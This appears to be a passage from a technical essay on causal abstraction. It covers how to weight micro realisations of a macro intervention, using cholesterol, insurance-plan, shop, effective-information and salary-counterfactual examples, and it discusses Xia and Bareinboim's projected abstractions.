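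*Lost in Aggregation* imposes the condition because it deals with linear models, where researchers usually report an effect as a single number. The condition is easier to meet in these models. Suppose the average of component j under the intervention is cⱼ + a·dⱼ, where dⱼ is the amount by which that component rises when the aggregate rises by one unit. The effect on the outcome is then β₁d₁ + … + βₖdₖ, where βⱼ is the effect of one unit of component j. This doesn't depend on a, but it does depend on how the increase is divided among the components. In one of the paper's simulations, the aggregate is the sum of two components with effects of 1 and 2. Raising the aggregate by one unit raises the outcome by 1 if only the first component changes, by 2 if only the second does, and by 1.5 if both rise equally.

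### Weights from the policy or device

If someone knows how the intervention will be carried out, the weights should describe that. The intervention kernel from *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* records them. For the drug in the table above, the kernel is:

| Setting of total cholesterol | Both low | Low HDL, high LDL | High HDL, low LDL | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
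| low | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| medium | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mixture formula gives a heart disease rate of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 for the medium row. The kernel has to change when the clinic's practice changes. If the clinic moves half of its patients to a diet that always produces a medium total through high LDL, w becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. The heart disease rate then rises to 0.485, almost exactly what it would be if nobody intervened.

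The paper also models the temperature of an enclosed space with three variables: the settings of two air conditioners at eight in the morning and the reading of a thermometer at noon. Setting the reading to some value could mean holding a lighter next to the thermometer, taping its needle in place, or swapping it for a digital one that shows only whole degrees. The model represents all of these as do(T = t). If the model also included how comfortable people feel, taping the needle would not affect their comfort, but using the air conditioners to change the room's temperature would. The example shows that the list of realisations can depend on what the macro variable measures as well as on the system it describes.

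People often know an intervention only by its high-level description because they can't observe the details. Beckers and colleagues point out that people may still know enough about the mechanism to say which micro interventions are likely to underlie it, and call the resulting probabilities an intervention distribution. In their climate model, one setting of the coarse wind variable corresponds to many detailed wind maps, and a distribution over those maps yields a distribution over the coarse temperature variable.

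Policy-based weights are the right choice for predicting the effects of a particular drug, diet or programme, but someone has to estimate them. For cholesterol, a clinic could do this by measuring HDL and LDL in a sample of treated patients. The weights would then hold only for that treatment and for patients who respond to it in the same way.

### Natural weights

Natural weights copy the mix of micro states that occurs when nobody intervenes:

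w(x | m) = P(X = x | M = m).

A medium total comes from high LDL in 32% of people and from high HDL in 12%, so the weights are 0.32/0.44 = 8/11 and 0.12/0.44 = 3/11. The heart disease rate is 8/11 × 0.8 + 3/11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.609.

Zhu and colleagues call an intervention with these weights a natural macro intervention. They prove that it gives the same outcome distribution as conditioning on the macro variable if nothing influences both the components and the outcome. Nothing does in the cholesterol model, so 0.609 is also the rate among people who already have a medium total. A researcher who is confident that there is no such common cause can work out the effect of a natural macro intervention without a micro model or measurements of HDL or LDL.

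They illustrate the difference from other weights with two identical shops that sell the same two products. Each owner wants to know how total revenue depends on the total number of items sold. Suppose the first product costs £10 and the second £2, and the sales of each vary independently and by the same amount. The owner of shop A sets the total and lets the mix of products be whatever it usually is at that total. On average, half of each extra sale is then of the first product, so an extra item adds £6 to revenue. The owner of shop B leaves the first product alone and adjusts the advertising for the second until the total is right, so an extra item adds only £2. Both owners are correct about their own interventions. (Shop B's relation also looks confounded at the macro level, although nothing confounds the individual products.)

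It isn't always obvious how to carry out a natural macro intervention, because it involves a random draw from a distribution that may be complicated. Zhu and colleagues therefore also define a deterministic version, the shift intervention, that can reproduce the same coefficient. In the shops, for example, adding half an item of each product for every unit increase in the total gives £6 without a random draw.

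Natural weights are also convenient for events such as a variable exceeding a threshold. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) uses them to define an intervention that brings about such an event. The intervention draws the variable from its usual distribution among the cases in which the event occurs. Equal weights would not work if the variable had no upper limit, because no uniform distribution covers an unlimited range.

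#### When natural weights stay the same

Natural weights depend on the population. If 40% of people had high HDL instead of 20%, the two ways of having a medium total would be equally common, at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 each. The natural weights would then be one half each and the rate would be 0.45, even though cholesterol's effect on the heart had not changed. Zhu and colleagues accept that, under their definition, the same macro intervention stands for different micro interventions in different populations.

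This dependence disappears in a model of a medical sensor. The sensor measures a patient's true value X several times, with an independent error each time. It then displays a result Y, which is the average of the measurements plus a small error from starting and stopping the device. A macro model can replace the separate measurements with their average. Setting the average to 120 then has many realisations, such as measurements of 118, 120 and 122, or of 110, 120 and 130. They all lead to the same distribution of Y, because Y depends on the measurements only through their average.

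A modeller who also wants to answer questions about the individual measurements can put them back into the macro model as variables that depend on the summary. The model draws them from their usual distribution given the summary, which is the same as using natural weights. The probabilities match those of the original model only if the summary contains all the information the measurements carry about X and everything about them that matters for Y. The average is enough if the errors are normally distributed with a fixed, known spread. If the spread depends on X, the scatter of the measurements is also evidence about X, so the summary must also include the sum of their squares.

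Once the summary contains all this information, the distribution of the measurements given the summary no longer depends on X. The natural weights are then the same for healthy and sick patients. Total cholesterol lacks this property, because genes or habits that affect HDL change the mix of people with a medium total.

#### What can go wrong

*Lost in Aggregation* warns that observation can't always supply the weights. Some values of the aggregate may never occur without an intervention, so there are no frequencies to copy for those values. This is a serious limitation, because people often use causal models to predict what would happen outside the range they have seen.

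Natural weights specify how to draw values for the components, but the researcher must still set the components to those values. Waiting until the aggregate takes the desired value only selects cases, which leaves any confounding in place. For example, if a gene raised LDL and separately damaged the heart, people with medium total cholesterol could have more heart disease than people with low total cholesterol, even if cholesterol had no effect on the heart.

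Zhu and colleagues recommend natural weights when nothing known about the system suggests a better distribution. Natural weights suit interventions that leave the usual mix unchanged, as shop A's does. They are a poor choice for a cholesterol drug, which typically acts on particular components, so there is no reason for the resulting mix to match the mix in untreated people.

### Equal weights

Equal weights give every realisation of a macro intervention the same probability. The resulting rate of 0.45 for a medium total is correct for a clinic that tosses a coin for each patient to choose between an HDL drug and an LDL diet.

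Their most prominent theoretical use is in the study of causal emergence, the idea that a coarse description of a system can be more causally informative than a detailed one. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures this with effective information. Put the system into each of its n states with probability 1/n, and record where it goes next. The effective information is

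EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D( P(next state | do(sᵢ)) ‖ P̄ ),

where P̄ is the average of the n distributions and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one distribution is from another. For a system with four states, EI is 2 bits if each state leads with certainty to a different next state, and 0 if every state leads to all four with equal probability.

To compare levels, Hoel defines setting a macro state as the equal average of setting each of its micro states, which is the mixture formula with equal weights. One of his examples has eight states. Each of the first seven leads to any of those seven with equal probability, and the eighth always leads to itself. The EI is about half a bit, because setting one of the first seven states gives little information about the next state. If the first seven are grouped into one macro state, the system has two states, each of which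 always leads to itself. The EI is then 1 bit, so the coarse description is more informative by this measure.

When cholesterol is the cause and heart disease is the effect, EI is about 0.21 bits for the four combinations of HDL and LDL but only about 0.01 bits for the three levels of total cholesterol. The medium total averages heart disease probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, which gives it a risk close to that of the other two totals. Someone who chose variables by maximising EI would therefore keep HDL and LDL separate.

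#### Why equal?

Hoel chooses a uniform distribution so that the measure depends only on what each state causes, not on how often it occurs. He compares this with a randomised trial. The comparison supports trying each macro state equally often, but it gives less support for weighting the micro states within a macro state equally. A trial could assign low, medium and high total cholesterol to equal numbers of patients and still produce every medium total with a drug that acts on HDL.

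*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, reports the criticism that there is no empirical basis for preferring the uniform distribution to others. Equal weights also depend on how finely someone describes the micro states. Suppose researchers split "high" HDL into "high" and "very high", and both carry the same risk. A medium total now has three realisations, two of which involve raised HDL. Giving each a weight of one third lowers the rate from 0.45 to 0.33, although the patients and the treatment are the same. Natural weights don't have this problem, because the new categories divide up the old frequency. For continuous variables, Zhu and colleagues note that "equal" has no meaning until someone chooses a reference measure, such as volume.

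Physics sometimes justifies equal weights. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a system in thermodynamic equilibrium, where the micro states compatible with a given volume or pressure are uniformly distributed whether someone has set that quantity or only observed it. Equal and natural weights are then the same, and both match the actual distribution of micro states.

#### Grouping states with different effects

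Another objection to Hoel's account is that it can group micro states with different effects, because giving them equal weights always produces a well-defined average effect. Suppose a machine can be sound, worn or broken. A sound machine stays sound and a broken one stays broken. A worn machine is repaired with probability 0.8 and breaks with probability 0.2. The EI is about 0.73 bits with all three states, and about 0.76 bits if "sound" and "worn" are merged into "working". Maximising EI therefore selects the coarser description, even though a machine set to "working" has no risk of breaking if it is sound and a 20% risk if it is worn.

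The coarse description also makes bad predictions over longer periods. With equal weights, a working machine breaks with probability 0.1 at each step, so the chance that it still works after ten steps is about 35%. In the micro model, every worn machine is either repaired or breaks in the first step, and no machine breaks after that. If half the working machines start out sound and half worn, 90% still work after ten steps. The predictions differ because the coarse description applies equal weights at every step, even though the mix of sound and worn machines has changed. Coarse-graining the states therefore doesn't commute with moving forward in time.

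Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, acknowledge both problems and add a constraint. Their machine-learning method searches for a coarse description that has high EI and also predicts the next micro state to within a set error. The constraint rules out groupings that predict the data badly, but it doesn't justify equal weights within a macro state. The method reweights the data so that all macro states count equally, but it applies the same factor to every micro state in a macro state, so those micro states keep the relative frequencies they had in the data.

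Another reply is that causal emergence doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) finds emergence with several measures of causal strength, under both the uniform distribution and the observed distribution of states. The exception is overall effective information under the observed distribution, which is never higher at the macro level. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) still recommends a uniform distribution but uses a revised measure that can detect emergence without it. These results rebut the objection that emergence is an artefact of the uniform distribution. They don't resolve the cholesterol question, because the rate under a medium total is still 0.45 with equal weights and 0.609 with natural ones.

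### Bounds without weights

A modeller with no basis for choosing weights can use the range from 0.1 to 0.8. The value for leaving people alone, 0.484, lies inside that range, so the modeller can't tell from the range whether a medium total is better.

A clinic may not need to know w exactly to tell whether the intervention is beneficial. If it knows that at least 60% of its treated patients will end up with high HDL, then w is at most 0.4 and the rate lies between 0.1 and 0.38. The intervention is beneficial throughout that range.

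The effect can also be unbounded. In the linear simulation from *Lost in Aggregation*, the components have effects of 1 and 2, and raising their sum by one unit has an effect of 2 − d₁, where d₁ is the change in the first component. If the first component rises by 11 and the second falls by 10, the sum rises by 1 and the outcome falls by 9. Without a limit on d₁, the effect can be any number, even though raising either component alone increases the outcome. The modeller has to rule out some realisations to get a useful range. For instance, if neither component is allowed to fall, the effect lies between 1 and 2.

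### Chance and ignorance

A weight of one half can represent either chance or ignorance. Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients and tosses a coin for each one to choose between the HDL drug and the LDL diet. The weights represent chance in how the clinic carries out the intervention, and about 450 patients will develop heart disease. Now suppose another clinic gives all of its 1,000 patients the same new drug. Its doctors know that the drug produces a medium total but not whether it does so through HDL or LDL, and they consider the two equally likely. The weights now represent the doctors' ignorance. Either about 100 patients or about 800 will develop heart disease, so the doctors can be fairly sure that the number won't be close to 450.

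For a single patient, the probability of heart disease is 0.45 in both clinics. If the first patient at the coin-tossing clinic falls ill, the next patient's risk is still 0.45, because the coin tosses are independent. At the other clinic, the first illness is evidence that the drug works through LDL. It raises the probability of that from 1/2 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 8/9, and the next patient's risk to 8/9 × 0.8 + 1/9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.72.

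Spirtes and Scheines mention a Bayesian answer that puts prior probabilities on the underlying variables, which can represent ignorance of this kind. An intervention kernel for a known treatment usually describes chance. Natural weights describe chance if the intervention preserves the usual mix, but they represent ignorance if someone uses them because they don't know how a drug works.

The distinction affects how far people can resolve the disagreements that worry Zhu and colleagues. Two doctors who disagree about the coin-tossing clinic can check its records. If they disagree about the new drug, both may be reasonable, since they may have read different studies. Measuring HDL and LDL in a few treated patients would do more to bring them to agreement than any argument about which weights are natural. The clinic could also stop giving the drug if the measurements showed that it worked through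 LDL, whereas an average of 0.45 would have made it look slightly better than doing nothing.

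## Computing the outcome distribution and building the macro model

Once the weights are chosen, the mixture formula gives the outcome distribution for a single macro intervention. A macro model also needs an equation for every macro variable, so that we can compute the effect of intervening on any of them without returning to the micro model. If the invariance condition holds, these equations are easy to write, because the macro values contain everything that matters downstream. Xia and Bareinboim show how to write them when the condition fails. They call the result a projected abstraction and explain it with the earlier insurance example, in which the companies that sell the plans also play a part.

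### The insurance model

Two companies each have half of the customers and sell the same three plans.

| Plan | Price | Share of company 1's customers | Share of company 2's customers | Probability that a claim succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | cheap | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| x₂ | cheap | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| x₃ | expensive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The company affects a claim's success only through the plan. The data scientist records only the price category and wants to know how many claims would succeed if everyone had a cheap plan.

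### Hiding part of a variable

Projection is a standard way to remove a whole variable from a causal model. Suppose the data scientist wants to leave out the plan. The equation for approval takes the plan as an input, so she replaces that input with the equation that computes the plan from the company. The new equation computes approval directly from the company, and the smaller model gives the same results for the remaining variables.

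Coarse variables often keep part of the detail. *Neural Causal Abstractions* describes a study of restaurant meals that records the restaurant, the dish, the grams of carbohydrate (C), fat (F) and protein (P), and the customer's body mass index. The macro model leaves out the restaurant and replaces the three nutrients with calories, calculated as 4C + 9F + 4P. A meal with 50 grams of carbohydrate has 200 calories, and so does one with 32 grams of carbohydrate and 8 grams of fat. If the two meals affect body mass index differently, the calorie count omits information relevant to that effect.

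Xia and Bareinboim handle such cases with a partial projection. It splits a micro variable into the part that the macro variable keeps and a hidden component that contains the rest. A function δ (delta) puts the two back together. In the insurance model, the kept part is the price category and the hidden component is the name of a cheap plan:

- δ(cheap, x₁) = x₁
- δ(cheap, x₂) = x₂
- δ(expensive, either name) = x₃

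The macro model keeps the price category as a variable and adds the hidden component to its unobserved causes. The approval equation takes both as inputs, uses δ to rebuild the plan from them, and then computes approval from the plan as before.

For example, if a customer of company 1 has plan x₂ and their claim succeeds in the micro model, then in the macro model the same customer has a cheap plan with hidden component x₂, and the claim also succeeds. A partial projection must reproduce the micro model in this way under every intervention, whenever the hidden component has the same value as in the micro model.

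Many macro models satisfy this requirement because it doesn't determine the realisation weights, which are the probabilities of each hidden value when someone sets the price category to "cheap".

### Choosing the distribution of the hidden component

Xia and Bareinboim consider several ways of interpreting "give everyone a cheap plan". They reject always using x₁, or always using x₂, as arbitrary. They also consider the smallest and largest values the answer could take. The smallest is the share of customers whose claims would succeed under both cheap plans, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. The largest is the share whose claims would succeed under at least one of them, which is 91%. Both values fall outside the 10% to 90% range that fixed mixes of the two plans can produce. To reach 91%, someone would have to know which plan would work for each customer and assign it.

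The more appealing idea of giving each customer the cheap plan they would have had anyway doesn't settle what to give the half who would have had the expensive plan. It also makes the hidden component depend on the unobserved causes that determine whether a customer's plan is cheap or expensive. The price category and approval would then share a cause, although the plan and approval share none in the micro model. This makes the effect harder to estimate from data.

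They therefore draw the plan at random. Natural weights for the whole population would give x₁ and x₂ a probability of one half each, and 50% of claims would succeed at both companies. Xia and Bareinboim object that company 1 is much more likely than company 2 to provide the good cheap plan, so the answer should depend on the company. Their solution is to calculate natural weights separately for each setting of the variable's direct causes:

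w(x | m, z) = P(X = x | τ(X) = m, Z = z),

where X is the plan, m is the price category and Z is the company.

At company 1, the weight on x₁ is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and the success rate under a cheap plan is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2, the weight on x₁ is 0.2, and the success rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The hard intervention "cheap plan" is again a soft intervention in the micro model, but the probabilities of the random draw now differ between the companies.

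Since each company has half the customers, the overall rate is 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.5. Xia and Bareinboim report 0.596 instead. They get this by giving company 1 a 70% share of the customers and company 2 a 30% share, but the model in their main text gives each company half. (An appendix repeats the model with the 70% share, and there the calculation uses equal shares.)

### The algorithm and what it guarantees

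Given a micro model and an abstraction map, Xia and Bareinboim's algorithm builds the whole macro model:

1. Copy the micro model's unobserved causes and their probabilities.
2. Create one macro variable for each group of micro variables, with one value for each set of micro states that the map merges.
3. Split each micro variable into a kept part and a hidden component, and add the hidden component to the unobserved causes.
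4. Give the hidden components the probabilities of the corresponding micro states, conditional on the macro value and its causes.
5. Write the equation for each macro variable. The equation rebuilds the micro inputs from the macro inputs and the hidden components, applies the original micro equations, and converts the result to a macro value with the abstraction map.

In the insurance model, the equation for the company stays the same. The equation for the price category picks a plan exactly as the micro model does, then outputs only "cheap" or "expensive". The equation for approval first rebuilds the plan. If someone sets several macro variables at once, the model draws their hidden components separately, because a joint draw could create a spurious link between them.

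The paper's Theorem 1 guarantees that, given the weights from step 4, the resulting macro model agrees with the micro model on every observational, interventional and counterfactual question about the macro variables. For example, the macro model's answer to "what if everyone had a cheap plan?" matches the result of a random draw in the micro model that uses those weights. The theorem doesn't establish that the weights describe a real policy. In the cholesterol model, HDL and LDL have no recorded causes, so the algorithm would use the ordinary natural weights, which would be wrong for the clinic whose drug mostly raises HDL.

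### Why the macro graph needs new arrows

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the second variable's equation uses the first. The graph of the insurance model is company → plan → approval. The macro graph has price category in place of plan, and it also needs an arrow from company to approval, because the success rate under a cheap plan is 0.74 at one company and 0.26 at the other. Without that arrow, the graph would imply that the company makes no difference to approval once someone has set the price category.

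The new arrow is there because the company helps predict a customer's plan even when the price category is known. The companies treat claims the same way, so two customers with plan x₁ have the same chance of success at either company.

Xia and Bareinboim give three rules for adding arrows when a macro variable X merges values with different effects on another variable Y. A double-headed arrow (↔) means that two variables share an unobserved cause.

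| If the graph contains | Add |
|---|---|
| Z → X → Y | Z → Y |
| Z ← X → Y | Z ↔ Y |
| Z ↔ X → Y | Z ↔ Y and X ↔ Y |

An added arrow can trigger the rules again, so the analyst repeats them until nothing changes.

The first rule produces the arrow from company to approval. It would also add an arrow from dish to body mass in the restaurant study if different nutrients have different effects.

The second rule concerns a variable with two effects. In the cholesterol model, total cholesterol affects both heart disease and Disease 1, the illness that high HDL tends to cause. Suppose someone sets the total to medium using natural weights. Patients with Disease 1 probably have a medium total because their HDL is high, which protects the heart, so only about 36% have heart disease, compared with about 77% of patients without Disease 1. Neither illness causes the other, but both depend on which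 kind of cholesterol is high. The graph needs a double-headed arrow between them because the total leaves out that information.

For the third rule, Xia and Bareinboim change the insurance example so that the data scientist records each customer's hospital instead of their insurance company. People choose a hospital that their company covers, so the company is now an unobserved cause of both the hospital and the plan. If the weights depended only on recorded causes, they would be the same for every customer, and the success rate under a cheap plan would no longer differ between hospitals. But the change in record-keeping doesn't affect the customers or their plans.

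The full version of the rule therefore lets the weights depend also on unobserved causes that the plan shares with other macro variables, such as the company in this example. It ignores unobserved causes that affect only the plan, because including them would bring back the problem with giving each customer the cheap plan they would have had anyway. The rule separates the two kinds by how each setting of the unobserved causes changes the other variables' equations. If two settings give the same equations, they lead to the same weights.

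Xia and Bareinboim prove that a graph with the added arrows imposes no false constraints on the macro model. They also argue that an analyst can't leave out any of these arrows, although one may make no difference for particular probabilities. In their own version of the cholesterol model, diet affects both HDL and LDL, so the first rule adds an arrow from diet to heart disease. With the probabilities they chose, however, the two ways of having a medium total are equally common under either diet, so diet doesn't affect heart disease once someone has set the total.

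### When data can answer a macro question

The algorithm needs the full micro model, which researchers rarely have. They usually have data and some idea of the causal graph, which shows which variables affect which. Data and a graph identify the answer to a question if every model that fits both implies the same answer.

Xia and Bareinboim prove that the data identify the answer to a macro question exactly when standard methods can identify it from the macro graph, including its new arrows, and the data in macro form. An analyst can therefore use existing tests without knowing the full micro graph.

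In the insurance model, the company affects both the price category and approval in the macro graph, so the analyst adjusts for it:

P(success | do(cheap)) = Σ_z P(success | cheap, z) · P(z).

The formula averages the success rates among cheap-plan customers at each company, weighted by each company's share of all customers. This requires data on each customer's company, price category and claim result, but not on which cheap plan the customer has. The data contain the rates of 0.74 and 0.26 directly.

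An analyst who left out the new arrow would see no need to adjust and would use the success rate among all cheap-plan customers. In this example that rate is also 0.5, because both companies sell cheap plans to half their customers. But suppose company 2 sold cheap plans to 90% of its customers, still with four customers on x₂ for every one on x₁. Company 2 would then have about 64% of all cheap-plan customers, and the overall success rate on cheap plans would be about 0.43, while the adjusted answer would still be 0.5.

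In the hospital example, however, the third rule adds a double-headed arrow between the price category and approval, which means they share an unobserved cause. Standard methods then can't identify the effect of one on the other from observational data alone, so the data scientist would need an experiment or further assumptions.

The analyst must also know which macro variables merge values with different effects. An analyst who isn't sure can safely assume they all do, but this adds arrows to the graph, so the analyst can answer fewer questions from the data.

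### Two experiments with coloured digits

Xia and Bareinboim test the method on Colored MNIST, a coloured version of the MNIST handwritten digits. They use neural causal models, which are structural causal models with a neural network for each equation. *Neural Causal Abstractions* also uses these models, with random numbers between 0 and 1 as the unobserved causes. The researcher supplies the causal graph, and training adjusts the networks until the model reproduces the data.

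The first experiment tests whether the new arrows matter. The micro graph is digit → image → label, where the label is a prediction of the image's colour. The abstraction map reduces each image to "light" or "dark". The task is to estimate the probability of each label when someone sets the shade, given the digit. Xia and Bareinboim train three models:

- one on the full images, with no abstraction
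- one on the shades, with the original graph
- one on the shades, with an added arrow from digit to label

The errors of the first and third models fall as the number of training samples increases. The second model doesn't learn the correct answer however much data it gets, because its graph forces the answer to be the same for every digit. The model trained on full images has larger errors than the one with the added arrow, which Xia and Bareinboim attribute to its higher-dimensional data. Abstraction therefore made the estimate more accurate in this test, but only with the right graph.

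The second experiment generates images. The digit and the colour both affect the image, and they are also associated with each other, so that 0s are usually red and 5s are usually cyan. Xia and Bareinboim ask each model for three kinds of image:

| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Images whose digit is 0 | red 0s |
| Images after someone sets the digit to 0 | 0s in all colours |
| Images that had a 5, as they would have looked with a 0 | cyan 0s |

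A model that only learns which images go with which digits gets only the first request right. An earlier neural causal model by the same researchers handles all three reasonably well if it summarises each image in 16 numbers. With a single bit, it can't produce proper images, because it has to reconstruct the whole image from that summary.

The new method, projected sampling, also uses one binary digit but produces good images for all three requests. It draws the detail missing from the summary at random from the distribution of the hidden component. Xia and Bareinboim give the example of an image that takes 100 bits to describe and a summary that contains 10. The earlier method has to reconstruct the image from the 10 bits alone, and the result is blurred or wrong. Projected sampling keeps the 10 bits and draws the other 90, so it produces a complete image whatever the size of the summary.

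The draw uses weights that depend on the image's causes, so the method can produce a cyan 0 even though a single bit couldn't record both the shape and the colour. The method still has to learn how images vary for each digit and colour, but projected sampling moves that task from the summary to the random draw.

The images are evidence that the method can sample from a mixture. They don't test whether the weights suit a real intervention, because the correct results come from the same simulated system that supplies the weights.

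### Should the weights depend on upstream causes?

*Lost in Aggregation* requires interventions on an aggregate to be surgical, meaning they cut the components off from all their usual causes. The realisation weights then can't depend on those causes. The paper acknowledges that this requirement is strong, since an experimenter may control only the aggregate. But it argues that any weaker requirement risks mistaking confounding for a causal effect, as conditioning on the aggregate does.

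The paper is about sums of continuous components, but the requirement also makes sense for insurance plans. A surgical intervention would draw x₁ or x₂ with the same probabilities at both companies. Surgicality doesn't say what those probabilities should be. With natural weights for the whole population, they are one half each, and the two rules give these success rates for "everyone has a cheap plan":

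| Weights | Company 1 | Company 2 | All customers | All customers, if company 2 sold cheap plans to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depend on the company | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ignore the company | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 |

The objection about conditioning doesn't apply to Xia and Bareinboim's rule in this example. Suppose the plan had no effect on claims, but company 1 approved 90% of them and company 2 approved 10%, and company 2 sold cheap plans to 90% of its customers. The success rate would then be about 39% among cheap-plan customers and 77% among expensive-plan customers, so conditioning would make cheap plans look harmful. Their rule leaves each company with half the customers under either intervention, so it gives 50% for both price categories and correctly shows no effect.

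Their rule also lets the macro model use the same hidden component whether or not anyone intervenes. Among customers who already have a cheap plan at company 1, 74% of claims succeed. If the hidden component did not depend on the company, the macro model would predict 50% for these customers, which would not match the data. Someone who wants surgical weights has to store them separately, for example in an intervention kernel, and use them only for interventions.

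The two rules describe different policies. Weights that depend on the insurance company suit a policy that lets the company choose each person's cheap plan in its usual way. For example, an employer might tell its staff to switch to a cheap plan with their current insurer. The prediction then assumes that people who leave the expensive plan get the same mix of cheap plans as existing cheap-plan customers, which may not be true. Weights that ignore the company suit a policy that assigns plans without regard to it, such as a regulator's lottery between the two cheap plans.

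Surgical weights are also better for isolating the company's own contribution. Under company-dependent weights, the success rate for cheap plans is 48 percentage points lower at company 2, and someone who sees only the macro model might conclude that company 2 rejects valid claims. With surgical weights the gap disappears, because the companies differ only in the plans they sell.

*Lost in Aggregation* allows that some reasonable interventions may not cut every link between the components and their causes. It also notes that different groups in a population may have different intervention distributions, each with its own local effect. If each company counts as a group, the plan draw is surgical within each company, and 0.74 and 0.26 are the local effects.

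This compromise works when the upstream cause is recorded. In the hospital example, the weights depend on a company that the data scientist can't see, so she can't form the groups, and observational data alone don't identify the effect. A surgical definition is more useful there because she could run the intervention herself, assigning the two cheap plans at random with known probabilities.

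## Answering a counterfactual about a particular case

The success rates in the insurance model describe groups of customers. A counterfactual about one person also has to take account of what actually happened to that person. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's short note *Ambiguous Counterfactuals*, which credits Matthias Georg Mayer with pointing out the problem, gives a simple example. A salary S depends on years of education E and years of experience X:

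S = aE + bX.

A candidate has five years of each, so their salary is 5a + 5b. What would it be if they had no education?

The answer depends on what the candidate would have done with the five years. "No education" is a macro intervention, and the note considers two ways it could be realised.

| Instead of studying, the candidate | Probability | Years of experience | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| plays video games | 2/3 | 5 | 5b |
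| works | 1/3 | 10 | 10b |

The mean is 2/3 × 5b + 1/3 × 10b = 20b/3.

The note writes the salary as 5b + bY, where Y is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. That formula pays the candidate for only one extra year of work instead of five. It should read

S = 5b + 5bY.

The slip can change the conclusion. Suppose a year of education adds £1,000 to the salary and a year of experience adds £2,000, and the candidate now earns £15,000. With the note's formula, they would earn £10,000 or £12,000 without education, both less than they earn now. With the corrected formula, they would earn £10,000 or £20,000. The mean, about £13,333, is still below their current salary, but they would have a one in three chance of earning more.

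### Where the second answer comes from

The salary equation on its own gives only one answer, 5b. A structural causal model that contains only this equation doesn't connect education with experience, so do(E = 0) leaves experience at five years. The answer of 10b depends on an unstated limit on the candidate's time. In the note, this limit is X + E = 10, meaning the candidate had ten years and spent all of them studying or working.

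A causal equation is a poor way to express this limit. With X = 10 − E, setting education to zero would correctly give ten years of experience. But setting experience to ten years would leave education at five, because an intervention on an effect doesn't change its cause. The candidate's total would then be fifteen years, which exceeds the limit of ten.

In the models that Beckers and colleagues propose, a constraint limits which states are possible and works in both directions, so an intervention can have no solution. If someone sets education to zero and experience keeps its own equation, experience stays at five years, and 0 + 5 is not 10. Under their rules, every claim about such an intervention is vacuously true, including both "the salary would be 10b" and "the salary would not be 10b".

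They illustrate the problem with a model that records the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The temperature is 35 °C, and a patient would get heatstroke at 40 °C. If the Fahrenheit variable is set to 104 while the Celsius variable stays at 35, the model has no solution. Their disconnect operation, which earlier let LDL absorb a change in total cholesterol, lets the Celsius variable rise to 40, and the patient gets heatstroke.

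The constraint X + E = 10 leaves no room for years spent on anything else, such as playing video games. If we add years of leisure L and require E + X + L = 10, the same intervention on education can give either of the note's answers, depending on which variables we disconnect.

| Disconnected | Experience | Leisure | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no solution | no solution | none |
| leisure | 5 | 5 | 5b |
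| experience | 10 | 0 | 10b |
| both | anything from 0 to 10 | the remaining years | anything from 0 to 10b |

Disconnecting one variable therefore selects a realisation by holding the other fixed. In another of their examples, someone wants to change the horizontal coordinate of a point at (3, 4) to 4. They can slide the point sideways to (4, 4), keeping its height, move it outward along the line from the origin to about (4, 5.3), keeping its angle, or rotate it around the origin to (4, 3), keeping its distance from the origin. The options also depend on the target. Rotation can't bring the horizontal coordinate to 6, because the point is only 5 units from the origin.

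Beckers and colleagues note that a model with constraints can also contain both a micro model and its macro model, with the abstraction map as the constraint. The constraints determine which combinations are possible but don't assign probabilities to them. With both variables disconnected, the candidate could have spent all ten years on leisure and earned nothing. The note's weights rule this out by giving all the probability to two of the possible combinations.

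### How evidence changes the weights

According to the note, one realisation might be more plausible than another because of the candidate's country. In a poor country, someone who doesn't go to school has to work, while in a rich country they can waste the time. If this is always true, the weight of 1/3 on working is the probability that the candidate comes from a poor country. The country is an unobserved cause, so the abduction step of the standard method for counterfactuals applies to it.

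If the employer learns that the country is poor, only one realisation remains and the salary is 10b. If it is rich, the salary is 5b. Weaker evidence shifts the weights without settling the matter. Suppose the candidate speaks a language that 60% of candidates from poor countries speak and 20% of those from rich ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a poor country rises from 1/3 to

(1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 0.6,

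and the expected salary rises from 20b/3 to 0.4 × 5b + 0.6 × 10b = 8b. The candidate's current salary doesn't help, because it is 5a + 5b in either country.

The candidate's education does help us guess which country they come from, if people in rich countries are more likely to go to school. The relevant probability is the share from poor countries among people with five years of education, like the candidate. Natural weights would instead use the share among people with no education. If that share is 90%, the expected salary would be 0.1 × 5b + 0.9 × 10b = 9.5b. That is a good estimate for a stranger who never went to school, but not for the candidate, who did.

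In general, let e be the evidence about the case, u the unobserved causes and Yₓ(u) the outcome under micro state x. The probability that the outcome would have been y if the macro variable had been m is

P(Yₘ = y | e) = Σᵤ P(u | e) · Σₓ w(x | m, u) · [Yₓ(u) = y],

where the bracket is 1 if the equality holds and 0 if not. This is the standard three-step method, except that the action step draws a realisation, with weights that may depend on the unobserved causes. In the salary example, u is the country.

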